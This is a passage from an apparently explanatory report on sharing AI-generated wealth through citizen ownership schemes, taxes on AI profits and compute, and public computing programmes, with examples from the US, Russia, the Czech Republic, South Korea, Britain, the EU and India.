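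The argument for spreading ownership early is mainly political. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, warn that by the time most people need income support, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid the taxes that would pay for it. Growiec and colleagues add that dividends grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a government has to keep raising a basic income, and capital owners would lobby for smaller increases. In their model, though, taxing away all returns on capital and dividing the money equally would give people the same incomes as dividing the capital itself.

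A government would find it harder to take away people's shares than to cut a yearly payment, but it could still take them. Argentina took over its citizens' private pension accounts in 2008, and Hungary pushed nearly all workers with such accounts back into the state system soon after. Both governments offered claims on state pensions in return.

Huang and Manning also count education as capital. They cite the GI Bill, which paid for American veterans' schooling and helped them buy homes after the Second World War. Under near-total automation, education might still improve people's lives, but it would no longer earn them much, so they would have to rely on financial assets for income.

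### Trump Accounts

Congress created Trump Accounts in July 2025 for children under 18 who have a Social Security number. The government deposits $1,000 only for U.S. citizens born from 2025 through 2028. Family, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year, of which employers can provide up to $2,500, according to *Trump Accounts draw more than $1 billion in family contributions* (Ramesh, 2026).

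Until the year the child turns 18, the money must stay in funds that track a broad index of American shares. The IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026) explains that the funds may not charge more than 0.1% a year or follow a single industry. Parents therefore can't put the whole account into AI companies or move any of it into bonds. Afterwards the account follows the usual rules for American retirement savings. People pay tax on what they withdraw and, before age 59½, usually a 10% penalty as well, unless they spend the money on education or a home.

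In October 2026 the Treasury opened accounts for 60 million children, in addition to the 10 million whose parents had already signed up, according to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026). But by early December only about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000 deposit, roughly a quarter of those who qualify by a Wall Street Journal calculation reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). The Treasury can open an account by itself, but the law allows the deposit only if an adult requests it, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026). EconoTimes also cites a September survey in which 45% of eligible parents did not know about the accounts. If poorer parents are less likely to apply, the deposit will miss many of the children who need it most.

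About 27 million of the accounts held just over $9 billion, an average of around $330 each. Most of that seems to have come from a $6.25 billion gift by the computer executive Michael Dell and his wife, Susan. The government had deposited about $1.7 billion, and family and friends slightly more than $1 billion.

### What $1,000 might become

Trump predicted that the children would be "quite rich by the time they're 18". The Council of Economic Advisers' *Trump Accounts Give the Next Generation a Jump Start on Saving* (2025) projects that the $1,000 alone would grow to $5,800 by then. The projection assumes that shares return about 10% a year, as they have in the past, and ignores inflation. Jacobson (2026), in *Could $1,000 seed money in a Trump account multiply to $243,000?*, reports that investment firms expect returns of only 4% to 7% a year over the next three decades.

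The table compares the official projection with a more cautious one, which uses a 6.7% return and 3% inflation. In the cautious version of the second row, the family adds $5,000, adjusted for inflation, at the start of every year.

| Balance at age 18 | Official projection | Cautious projection | Cautious projection in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government deposit only | $5,800 | $3,200 | $1,900 |
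| Maximum contributions | $303,800 | $221,000 | $130,000 |

At Norway's 3% a year, $1,900 would provide an income of $57. Automation could push share prices far above these forecasts, but even a balance ten times as large would provide only $570 a year.

A child whose family paid in the maximum would also have almost 70 times as much as one whose family paid in nothing. Rich families would have saved some of that money anyway, but the accounts give them a larger tax advantage. A 2023 bill by two Democrats, Senator Cory Booker and Representative Ayanna Pressley, would have started every child with $1,000 too, but would then have added as much as $2,000 a year for children in poorer families. The bill never got out of committee.

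### Russia's vouchers

In October 1992 Russia began issuing a privatisation voucher to every citizen, including children, for a fee of 25 roubles. About 144 million people collected one. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that it would one day be worth two Volga cars. Holders could bid for shares at an auction, buy shares in the company where they worked, hand the voucher to an investment fund, or sell it for cash. At an auction, the number of shares a voucher bought depended on how many vouchers other people bid for the same company.

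Many people sold their vouchers quickly. Consumer prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992, which destroyed people's savings, and many employers paid wages late. Hardly anyone had owned shares before, and companies published little information to help people choose. Street traders paid roughly $5 to $20 for a voucher during most of the programme. At $10 each, someone with $1 million could buy 100,000 of them. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, economists who advised the government, calculated in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that voucher prices valued all of Russian industry at less than $12 billion.

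Other people gave their vouchers to one of the hundreds of new investment funds, many of which later paid nothing or disappeared. Some people did well, especially those who exchanged their vouchers for shares in the gas company Gazprom and kept the shares.

But ordinary Russians would have owned little of industry even if nobody had sold a voucher. The public auctions usually offered less than a third of a company's shares. Workers and managers had first claim on their own company's shares, and in about three quarters of companies they chose an option that let them buy 51% at a price that inflation had made very low. By 1994 these insiders owned around two thirds of the typical privatised company. Most of them were workers, but managers could press workers to sell their shares or vote as told, since managers could threaten their jobs and often kept the list of shareholders.

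The vouchers expired in mid-1994, when the state still held large stakes in some of the best oil and metal companies. In late 1995 the government, short of money and facing a presidential election, borrowed from a few banks and put up some of those stakes as security. It never repaid the loans, so the banks could sell the shares at auctions they ran themselves, and they usually made sure that their own affiliates won. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, gained 45% of the oil company Yukos through a loan of $159 million. Within two years the stock market valued the whole company at several billion dollars. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped these loans-for-shares deals, because the state had never distributed these shares to the public.

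### What economists dispute

Black, Kraakman and Tarassova (2000) blame the speed of the programme, because Russia privatised its companies before it had courts and company law that could stop managers from stealing from other shareholders. Defenders reply that managers were already stripping state companies of their assets, and that a slower sale would have given them more time to do so or to block privatisation altogether. Both accounts could be partly right, and no experiment can show which matters more.

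Treisman (2010) thinks that loans for shares has received too much of the blame. The deals involved only about a dozen companies, some of the prices were not far below the market price of small stakes at the time, and several of the companies later performed well. Russia's privatised companies in general did less well. Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2006) estimated that privatisation lowered manufacturers' productivity by about 3% in Russia, but raised it by about 15% in Romania and 8% in Hungary.

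Russia was also in a deep slump, so Russians may have sold their shares for less than people would during an AI boom. But people who had just lost their wages to automation might be nearly as desperate for cash.

### The Czech funds

In 1992 adults in Czechoslovakia could pay 1,035 koruna, about a week's average wage, for a voucher booklet of 1,000 points to bid for company shares. They could not legally sell the points, but they could later sell the shares.

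Few people were interested until Viktor Kožený, a young Harvard graduate, set up investment funds named after the university and promised people ten times the price of their booklet if they gave him their points. Rival funds made similar promises. About 8.5 million people eventually took part, and they put roughly 70% of their points into funds.

Control therefore became concentrated even though nobody could buy points for cash. Banks in which the state still had large stakes ran many of the biggest funds and lent to the companies those funds owned. Some managers moved assets out of funds and companies into their own businesses, a practice Czechs call "tunnelling". Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence.

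### Should people be allowed to sell?

Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate universal basic capital holdings, because otherwise the policy would stop reducing inequality. They do not model this effect, but it is plausible.

Suppose 100 people each receive a share that pays $1,000 a year, and ten of them are already rich. During a recession, 60 of the others want to sell their shares for $5,000 each, and each rich person is willing to buy six. Automation later raises the dividend to $10,000.

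| Yearly dividends per person after automation | Sale allowed | Sale banned |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people who wanted to sell | $0 | $10,000 |
| 30 people who wanted to keep their share | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 rich people | $70,000 | $10,000 |

If people can sell, the buyers recover the purchase price in six months, and most people end up with no income from capital.

The sellers may still have had good reasons. Someone who owed $5,000 at 40% interest was paying $2,000 a year on the debt, so clearing it by selling a share that brought in $1,000 a year would leave them $1,000 a year better off. A ban on sales would prevent this, and if automation never arrived, the ban would only have harmed them. The ban would also have to cover borrowing against shares, because otherwise lenders could end up owning the shares.

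A ban can also force people to carry risks they don't want. An older person who depended on AI shares could not move into something safer before a crash. Roemer's coupons would help because people could switch between companies. But anyone who wanted cash could choose a company that was selling its machines and paying out the proceeds, so regulators would have to prevent that too.

For half a century, Alaska Natives have held shares that they can't sell. In 1971 Congress settled their land claims by giving land and money to new Native corporations, and about 80,000 people received shares in them. The law banned sales for 20 years, and Congress later extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. The large regional corporations still belong mainly to Alaska Natives. But dividends have varied widely among them, and people born after the 1971 law had no automatic right to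 shares, so many could only inherit them or receive them as gifts. A permanent UBC scheme would need a way to include each new generation, such as Roemer's rule that shares return to the state at death.

### Who would vote the shares

People who keep their shares can still lose control of the companies. When millions of people each own a tiny stake, hardly anyone has a reason to study how a company is run. Shareholders in the Native corporations elect the directors themselves, but each corporation has only thousands of shareholders. In Trump Accounts, the index fund managers normally cast the votes, so neither the child nor the parents have a say. Citizens could choose among competing funds to vote on their behalf, although the Czech experience suggests the funds would need strict supervision.

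The shares could also carry no votes, which would probably make companies less hostile. Citizens would then depend on the controlling owners to pay dividends. In Russia during the 1990s, such owners often moved profits into companies they alone owned, leaving little for other shareholders. A law could require companies to pay a fixed part of their profit on citizens' shares, but the payment would work much like a tax on profit, and a later legislature could reduce it.

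## Taxing the returns to AI: South Korea's chip windfall and the proposed taxes

A government can also leave AI companies in private hands and tax their profits. South Korea already collects a large sum this way without any special AI tax. Two of its companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make much of the memory that AI data centres use, and the AI boom has multiplied their earnings.

### South Korea's chip windfall

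Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, almost nine times as much as a year earlier. Nearly all of it came from chips, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion. Together, the two companies' operating profits that quarter came to about 3.7 million won ($2,800) for each person in South Korea.

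Most of that is probably rent, because few companies can make these chips and demand exceeds what they can supply. Some of it makes up for bad years like 2023, when SK hynix and Samsung's chip division lost almost 23 trillion won between them. But at their current rate, they earn that much in about eleven days.

In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, proposed on Facebook that part of the gains go to all citizens as a "national dividend". He argued that the whole nation had spent half a century building the industrial base behind the boom. He warned that shareholders, key engineers and property owners around Seoul would get most of the benefit if the government did nothing. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026) reports that he cited Norway's oil fund as a model but did not commit to paying cash. The money could also go to young entrepreneurs, rural basic incomes,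 artists, pensions or education accounts.

South Korea's main share index fell by as much as 5.1% that day. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026) reports that it recovered part of the loss after Kim Yong-beom explained that he meant excess revenue from existing taxes, not a new tax on profits. The partial recovery suggests that investors feared a new tax. But Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) reports that the index had been close to a record 8,000 points, that Samsung was in a labour dispute, and that foreign media treated Kim's post as only one reason for the fall. The president's office called the proposal a personal opinion.

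### A fund, but no dividend yet

Two months later President Lee Jae Myung announced that the government would put the extra tax revenue into a fund for new industries and young people. Parliament approved this Future Fund on 2 December 2026. It should start with 201.5 trillion won, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). That is about 3.9 million won ($2,900) per person. Most of the money is "windfall revenue", which the budget ministry defines as tax receipts above their long-term trend. Another 39.2 trillion won is revenue above the official forecast.

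The fund will invest in AI, nuclear reactors, quantum technology, aerospace and other industries, and help young people with jobs, housing and the cost of having children, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). It therefore has more in common with China's industrial funds than with Alaska's dividend. The main opposition party wanted to repay government debt instead. It won a clause that lets the fund use surplus money to repay debt, and a rule that the government can change up to 20% of the fund's spending without parliament, instead of 30%, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

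The idea of a dividend came back almost immediately when Kim Min-seok, the chairman of the ruling party, suggested a cash payment called the "K-Bonus", because household incomes had fallen by 2.1% after inflation in the third quarter despite the chip boom. Some analysts calculated that the government could use 20% of the fund's planned spending for 2027, or 7.8 trillion won, to pay everyone about 150,000 won ($114). But Rhie Sang-min, a fiscal researcher, points out that the 20% rule covers only existing programmes (quoted in Kim, 2026, *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*). A new payment would need a supplementary budget and parliament's approval.

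The opposition calls the K-Bonus a way to buy votes and warns that it would add to inflation while the central bank is raising interest rates. The inflation risk seems small, since one payment would cost less than 1% of the 2027 budget. It would also use less than 4% of the fund, so people would get little of the windfall in cash.

South Korea's company tax takes at most about 27.5% of profits, including local tax, while Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits. A similar tax on chipmakers would bring South Korea nearly three times as much from the same profits, but the state would also have to bear most of the cost of new chip plants, as Norway does with oil fields.

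### When wages no longer pay for government

South Korea can collect its windfall through an ordinary company tax because most of its other revenue still comes from people who work and shop. Korinek and Lockwood ask what a government should tax when work and shopping no longer provide most of that revenue. They describe two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use much of the output themselves.

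Economists usually advise governments to tax wages and spending, tax rents where they can identify them, and leave the normal return on capital alone. Wage taxes stop working when there are few wages to tax. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a government can raise from them, as a share of output, is:

L ÷ (1 + ε × L)

L is the labour share, and ε measures how much people cut their working hours when a tax lowers their pay. If ε is 0.5, the government can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 33% when it is 40%, and 5% when it is 5%.

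American governments collect about 25% of GDP in taxes. Raising all of that from wages would take a tax rate of 42% at a labour share of 60%, and 63% at a labour share of 40%. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the labour share settles at 60% with new tasks for people and 40% without them. If the simulation is right, wage taxes could still pay for a government of today's size, though at painful rates. At a labour share of 5%, no wage tax rate would be high enough. Output might be much larger by then, so wage taxes could still raise as many dollars as they do now, but that money would make up for only a small part of what people had lost relative to the owners of machines.

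### Why a tax on spending also taxes wealth

Korinek and Lockwood want consumption taxes to take over in the first stage. The usual kind is a value-added tax (VAT), which most countries already have. A consumption tax reaches existing wealth as well as new income, because wealth is eventually spent on somebody's consumption and taxed then. It can still seem poorly suited to an economy in which a few people own nearly everything, because poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do.

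A consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t ÷ (1 + t) on wages and on the wealth people already have. If t is 50%, goods that cost $100 before tax cost $150, so a third of everything people spend goes to the government. If the government instead took a third of their wages and savings at the start, they could buy the same things.

The table shows this for someone who earns $60,000, already has $30,000, and invests all of it until it doubles.

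| | 50% tax on spending | One-third tax on wages and existing wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and savings | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Tax at the start | $0 | $30,000 |
| Amount invested | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Value after doubling | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Tax on spending | $60,000 | $0 |
| Goods the person can buy | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The government also ends up in the same position, because the $30,000 it collects early would double to $60,000 if invested. Neither tax discourages saving, since $1 of goods given up today still buys $2 of goods later. The tax does reduce the value of wealth that people accumulated before anyone expected it, but it can't discourage saving that has already happened.

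A government could also take part of existing wealth directly, as Sanders's bill would. Korinek and Lockwood accept that such a tax would be efficient if nobody expected it or feared a second one. They don't recommend it, because investors would fear a second one and many people would consider it expropriation.

If nobody earned wages, a government could make consumption almost equal by taxing it at a very high rate and paying everyone the same amount from the revenue. In practice, people would avoid such a high tax by buying on the black market or doing more for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Automation could make this problem worse, since a rich person whose own robots built a house and grew food would buy very little. Korinek and Lockwood therefore think governments may need to tax different goods at different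 rates, which most economists now consider more trouble than it is worth.

Raising all of today's American tax revenue from a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. Funding a basic income as well would require a higher rate, and the tax would reduce what that income could buy. At a 50% rate, a $30,000 payment would buy goods worth $20,000 before tax.

### If machines use most of what they make

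A consumption tax raises little money if the owners of AI hardly consume. Someone with a trillion dollars can't spend much of it on food and houses, and might put nearly all of it into more data centres. AI systems that controlled their own resources might do the same. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, a single AI entity owns all the capital, uses part of each year's output for its own purposes and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on what the government takes from the AI.

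If the government takes more now, the AI entity has less to reinvest, which leaves less to tax later. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a tree that is still growing. In their simplest model, the best tax rate depends only on how impatient people are. If people value consumption next year 4% less than consumption today, the government should take 4% a year.

The tax is 4% of everything the entity owns, including its machines, so it would take much more than 4% of income. Suppose the capital is worth $100 trillion and grows by 20% a year before tax. At the end of the first year the government takes 4% of $120 trillion, which is $4.8 trillion, or almost a quarter of that year's growth.

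Korinek and Lockwood also calculate a rate of about 11% for people who gain less from extra consumption as they become richer. Those people would take more now because they expect to be much richer later anyway. The table compares the two rates.

| Tax revenue, trillion dollars | 4% a year | 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| Year 10 | 17 | 24 |
| Year 20 | 71 | 46 |

The higher rate brings in more money for 14 years and less after that. The later figures show why a patient society would choose the lower rate, but they are not forecasts, because no economy can grow by 15% a year forever.

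Patience makes sense only if the government can still collect the tax later. Suppose people expected a 5% chance each year that the owners of AI would become strong enough to stop paying. They would value next year's revenue at 0.96 × 0.95, or about 91% of this year's, and the same formula would give a tax rate of about 9%. The model leaves out this risk, which a government would face if it tried to tax the owner of the entire economy.

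### What each tax would hit

Most proposals are for taxes that a government could introduce much sooner. Their effects on investment vary widely. Suppose two data centres each cost $100 million to build, and investors could earn 8% untaxed elsewhere. One data centre earns $8 million a year after replacing worn-out equipment, which is just enough to justify building it. The other earns $20 million, of which $12 million is economic rent.

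| Tax | Paid by the data centre earning $8 million | Paid by the data centre earning $20 million | Would investors still build the first one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow tax of 50% | $0 | $6 million | Yes |
| Capital income tax of 50% | $4 million | $10 million | No |
| Wealth tax of 4% on market value | $4 million | $10 million | No |
| Compute tax of 4% on the cost of hardware and buildings | $4 million | $4 million | No |

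The cash-flow tax works like Norway's special petroleum tax. The government bears half the cost of the data centre and takes half the income, so the figures in the table are what it receives beyond a normal 8% return on its own contribution. It must also share losses, which could be enormous if an AI boom ended badly. Companies should not be allowed to deduct interest, because they would then get relief twice for the same investment.

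Governments could also tax particular sources of rent. The classic example is land, excluding the buildings on it, since nobody can make more of it. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and unique collections of data. They warn that the supply of some things only looks fixed. A tax on known rare earth deposits, for example, could discourage companies from searching for new ones.

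A capital income tax is easier to administer because the government doesn't have to separate rents from normal returns, but it takes more from people who save for longer. If $100 earns 5% a year, it grows to $432 in 30 years. A 40% tax on each year's return leaves $243, or 44% less. Korinek and Lockwood would use this tax only if governments couldn't raise enough from consumption, though they would set it higher if some of the taxed income was rent that officials couldn't identify. Today's company taxes often exempt much of the normal return, because companies deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment.

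A wealth tax reaches founders who never sell their shares and receive no dividends. A rate of 2% takes two fifths of a 5% return, so it discourages saving about as much as a 40% tax on the return would. But owners must pay it even in years when they lose money, and the government has to value companies that aren't publicly traded.

Compute taxes apply to chips and data centres. Officials can find a data centre much more easily than they can work out where a piece of software earned its profit. But as the table shows, a tax on hardware falls as heavily on a struggling data centre as on a very profitable one. However, Korinek and Lockwood consider it efficient to tax the large rents that some chipmakers earn, as South Korea's memory makers do.

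A robot tax has similar problems. Bill Gates suggested one in 2017, according to Semafor, for companies that automate jobs away. The law would have to define a robot, and companies could design around the definition. Korinek and Stiglitz argued in 2025 that such a tax could still be useful because it would encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them. They found that this works only while workers still matter to production, so the tax might slow near-total automation but could not help people much afterwards.

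Token taxes apply to the use of AI. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of one. If only consumers paid the tax, it would be a kind of consumption tax. If businesses paid it too, they would pass it on in their prices, and products that needed AI at several stages of production would be taxed several times. A VAT avoids this by refunding businesses the tax on their purchases. Korinek and Lockwood would treat token taxes, digital services taxes and taxes on robot services in the same way.

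A fixed tax per token would also be easy to avoid, because developers could make each token carry more text. A tax set as a percentage of the price would be harder to avoid, but it would raise nothing from people who run a free model on their own computers.

### Should governments tax hardware or software?

Growiec and colleagues are much more favourable to taxing capital. They conclude that a basic income financed by capital taxes, or universal basic capital, is most likely to reduce inequality permanently once machines can do all essential tasks. Revenue from a tax on software alone would dwindle because, in their model, nearly all income goes to physical capital in the long run.

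Suppose a government taxes the income from software and the income from hardware at 30% each:

| | Early in automation | Much later |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Software income | 15 | 10 |
| Hardware income | 30 | 950 |
| Tax on software | 4.5 | 3 |
| Tax on hardware | 9 | 285 |

A software tax might reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because even fewer people own AI software than own other capital. But its revenue falls from 4.5% of total income to 0.3%, so it could not pay for a basic income in the long run.

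This objection applies less to the token tax that Korinek and Lockwood describe. The price of an AI service also covers the chips and electricity that run the model, so a percentage tax on the whole price would keep raising money even if the software itself earned nothing. The tax would not cover robots and factories unless governments also taxed their products.

The memory boom is an early sign that income may go to hardware. Samsung's third-quarter operating profit exceeded the roughly 85 trillion won that Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, reported in August (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다*). But Samsung's profit comes from a shortage. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, though new factories would eventually lower prices and reduce the extra profit.

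Korinek and Lockwood disagree with Growiec and colleagues about capital taxes partly because the two groups ask different questions. Korinek and Lockwood look for the taxes that redistribute income with the least harm to growth, so they include people's decisions about how much to save. Growiec and colleagues ask which policies reduce inequality and deliberately leave those decisions out. Only Korinek and Lockwood's framework can therefore be used to estimate how much investment a capital tax would prevent, but it relies on a government that collects very high consumption taxes and owners who eventually spend their money. If owners mostly reinvest, Korinek and Lockwood would also tax capital directly, so the two groups would nearly agree.

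### Countries without an AI company

South Korea can tax the windfall because the companies that earn it are Korean and have large factories there. Most countries have no leading AI developer or chip maker. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within those countries is the same whether foreigners own the AI or the AI keeps the income for itself.

A government in that position can't simply raise its capital tax. An investor who can earn 8% elsewhere would need 10.7% before tax in a country that takes a quarter of the return, so some data centres would go to other countries. Companies can't easily move a chip factory, but they can choose where to build the next one. Samsung, for example, is preparing to open a large plant in Texas.

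Software is even easier to tax in the wrong place. Suppose people and businesses in a country buy $10 billion of AI services a year from a foreign developer. Its local branch pays most of that money to a sister company in a tax haven for the right to sell the software, and reports a profit of only $200 million. The government can tax that small profit, or it can tax the use of the service:

| Tax | Revenue |
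|---|---|
| 25% tax on the reported local profit | $50 million |
| 3% digital services tax on all sales | $300 million |
| 20% VAT on household purchases of $4 billion | $800 million |

The VAT raises the most, and the developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters. But local people may end up paying it through higher prices. The developer might bear part of the tax if it had a monopoly and lowered its price to keep customers. Otherwise, the government would be collecting money from its people to give back to them. That could reduce inequality within the country but would bring in little of the income that foreigners earn from AI.

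The country would also need to earn the money it spends on foreign AI. If machines abroad could do everything its workers now do for export, it would have to rely on sources of income such as minerals, land, tourism, cheap electricity for data centres or foreign shares. Rents from minerals and good sites are easier to tax because the deposits and sites can't be moved abroad. Buying foreign shares, as Norway does, gives a country a claim on profits that it can't tax, but a poor country may have little to invest.

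### What governments have agreed

Governments could stop some of the competition between them by setting common rules. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a two-part deal. The first part would have let countries tax a quarter of the world's largest companies' profits above 10% of sales, based on where their customers were.

Suppose the AI developer in the example sells $200 billion of services worldwide and makes $60 billion in profit. Its profit above 10% of sales is $40 billion, and a quarter of that is $10 billion. A country with 5% of the sales could tax 5% of that $10 billion, or $500 million, which would raise $125 million at a 25% tax rate. That is more than twice what the country gets from the profit the company reports there, and the money would come from the developer's profit. Negotiators published a treaty in 2023, but it never took effect, largely because it needed American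 support.

The second part sets a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies. If a company pays less than that in one country, another country can collect the difference. Dozens of governments have adopted the minimum, but the Trump administration objected to foreign governments taxing American companies under it. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American companies from the rules that let other countries collect the difference. A country can still apply its own minimum tax to the profit that American companies report there, but not to profit they report elsewhere.

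Many of the leading AI developers are American, so the exemption weakens the agreement for the AI industry. Some countries, including France and Britain, have their own digital services taxes. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. United Nations members are negotiating another tax treaty and aim to finish in 2027, but the United States withdrew from those talks in February 2025.

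Growiec and colleagues argue that a basic income financed by taxes on capital would probably need international coordination. The history of the 2021 deal suggests this will be hard, because the countries where the most profitable companies are based gain the least from sharing the right to tax them. Countries with large markets have some bargaining power because AI companies want to sell there, but a small country can only threaten to give up a service that its own people and businesses need.

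### Who still owns the companies

Even a tax that raised a lot of money would leave the same people in charge of the companies. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026, almost 13 times what the K-Bonus would cost (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Ordinary Koreans benefit from part of that return through the national pension fund, one of the company's largest shareholders, but the tax itself would give them no votes and no say over what the company builds.

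Tax revenue can also make a government more dependent on the companies that pay it. The ruling party's policy chief, Kwon Chil-seung, acknowledges that two business groups account for much of the growth in South Korea's tax revenue. If those groups threatened to build their next factories abroad, ministers would have to take the threat seriously. When share prices fell in May, the government distanced itself from the dividend the same day, possibly in response.

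A wealth tax is a partial exception because it can slowly change who owns a company. A founder who sold 2% of their remaining shares every year to pay the tax would have about 55% left after 30 years. But the buyers could be other rich people, and founders with a special voting share, like Anthropic's, could still keep control.

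## Public compute: giving people computing power instead of money

Public compute would put some of the chips and data centres that AI runs on under public control, whereas a tax on AI companies leaves the companies in control of them. The term covers computing time that governments provide to researchers and small firms, AI services that a state runs for everyone, and a personal entitlement to computing power that people could use or sell. Only the entitlement could replace much of anyone's wages, and no country has tried it.

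### Computing for researchers and small firms

Few universities and start-ups can afford the chips that large AI companies use, so several governments supply or subsidise the chips. The United States does this through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in 2024. It has supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners provide the resources, including $30 million in computing and software pledged by Nvidia. In 2026 NSF made the programme permanent with a $35 million award for an operations centre, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) had given $35 million as the planned annual cost.

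California has passed a law for a similar service, CalCompute, with a publicly owned cloud platform. But according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for it, the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. Until then, the 14 people who are supposed to deliver a design by 1 January 2027 can't form a group.

Britain's main public AI supercomputer is Isambard-AI, in Bristol. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives its size as about 5,448 Nvidia chips, the same as when it opened in July 2025. The government plans to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030. Researchers can apply for up to 10,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and small firms for up to 20,000, according to Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Projects in fields the government has chosen, such as nuclear fusion and medical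 research, can get up to 1.4 million.

Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that 43 British universities have used the resource for 414 projects. About two fifths of users credit it with new products, services or other innovations. Users have a reason to praise free computing time, but there are also signs that demand is starting to exceed capacity.

The European Union has a much larger plan, for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists minimum sizes that add up to 600,000 advanced chips. Private companies will lead the consortia that build and run the sites, and the EU and its member states will buy computing time for researchers, public bodies and businesses. Public support could reach €10 billion, with another €20 billion expected from private investors, according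 to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. Only about €1 billion of the EU's own part is firm so far. In November the EU postponed the deadline for bids on the four smaller sites to February 2027 because member states needed more time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

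India rents chips from private providers and subsidises the price. By March 2026 it had 38,231 chips available at around 65 rupees (70 cents) an hour and had approved 190 projects, 78 of them with government bodies, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The advertised price is a little misleading. According to veda.ng, a personal website that examines the official price lists, 65 rupees applies to basic chips, while Nvidia's H100, which is suitable for training large models, cost 153 rupees. The site also cites a press report that users were running only 22% of the chips that providers had committed.

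Chinese cities hand out computing vouchers. In Shenzhen, a company or university that rents computing to train a large model can claim back up to half the bill, or 60% if it is a start-up, and the city has set aside up to 500 million yuan ($70 million) a year. Vouchers make computing cheaper for recipients but don't increase the supply of chips, so when chips are scarce, providers can raise their prices and keep part of the subsidy. China's new five-year plan also supports government purchases of computing and a national network that sends work to underused data centres, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026).

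None of these programmes is big enough to provide an income. The table divides their chip time equally among all residents, assuming the chips run constantly. It values an hour of chip time at $3, the top of the world price range that India's technology minister cited in Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*.

| Programme | AI chips | Time per resident each year | Value |
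|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's planned gigafactories | 600,000 | 11 hours 40 minutes | $35 |
| Britain's Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 41 minutes | $2 |
| India's subsidised chips | 38,231 | 14 minutes | $0.70 |

Europe's chips will be newer and might rent for twice as much, but $70 a year is still very little. The public money is also small by the industry's standards. Europe's €10 billion, Britain's £2 billion, the budget of India's whole AI programme and the American operations centre come to roughly $15 billion, spread over several years. Meta alone spent about $72 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on data centres and servers.

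### AI services for everyone

A state could also run an AI service that anyone can use, much as public libraries lend books. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download, and Lee Jae Myung promised free AI for all South Koreans in his presidential campaign.

A free AI service that replaced a $20-a-month subscription would save a person $240 a year, but it would not cover their rent. The service could be worth more than $240 a year to people who need it to deal with powerful organisations. For example, if insurers and benefit offices used AI to reject claims, someone without a good AI system of their own would struggle to contest the decision.

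### A trillion tokens each

In 2024 Altman suggested the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. TechSpot quotes him imagining that "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. He had already funded an experiment that gave people up to $1,000 a month in cash.

A year later Sam Altman proposed dividing up the world's AI capacity and giving everyone a trillion tokens. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* reports that he did not think monthly cheques would be good for people and wanted them to own a share of what AI creates.

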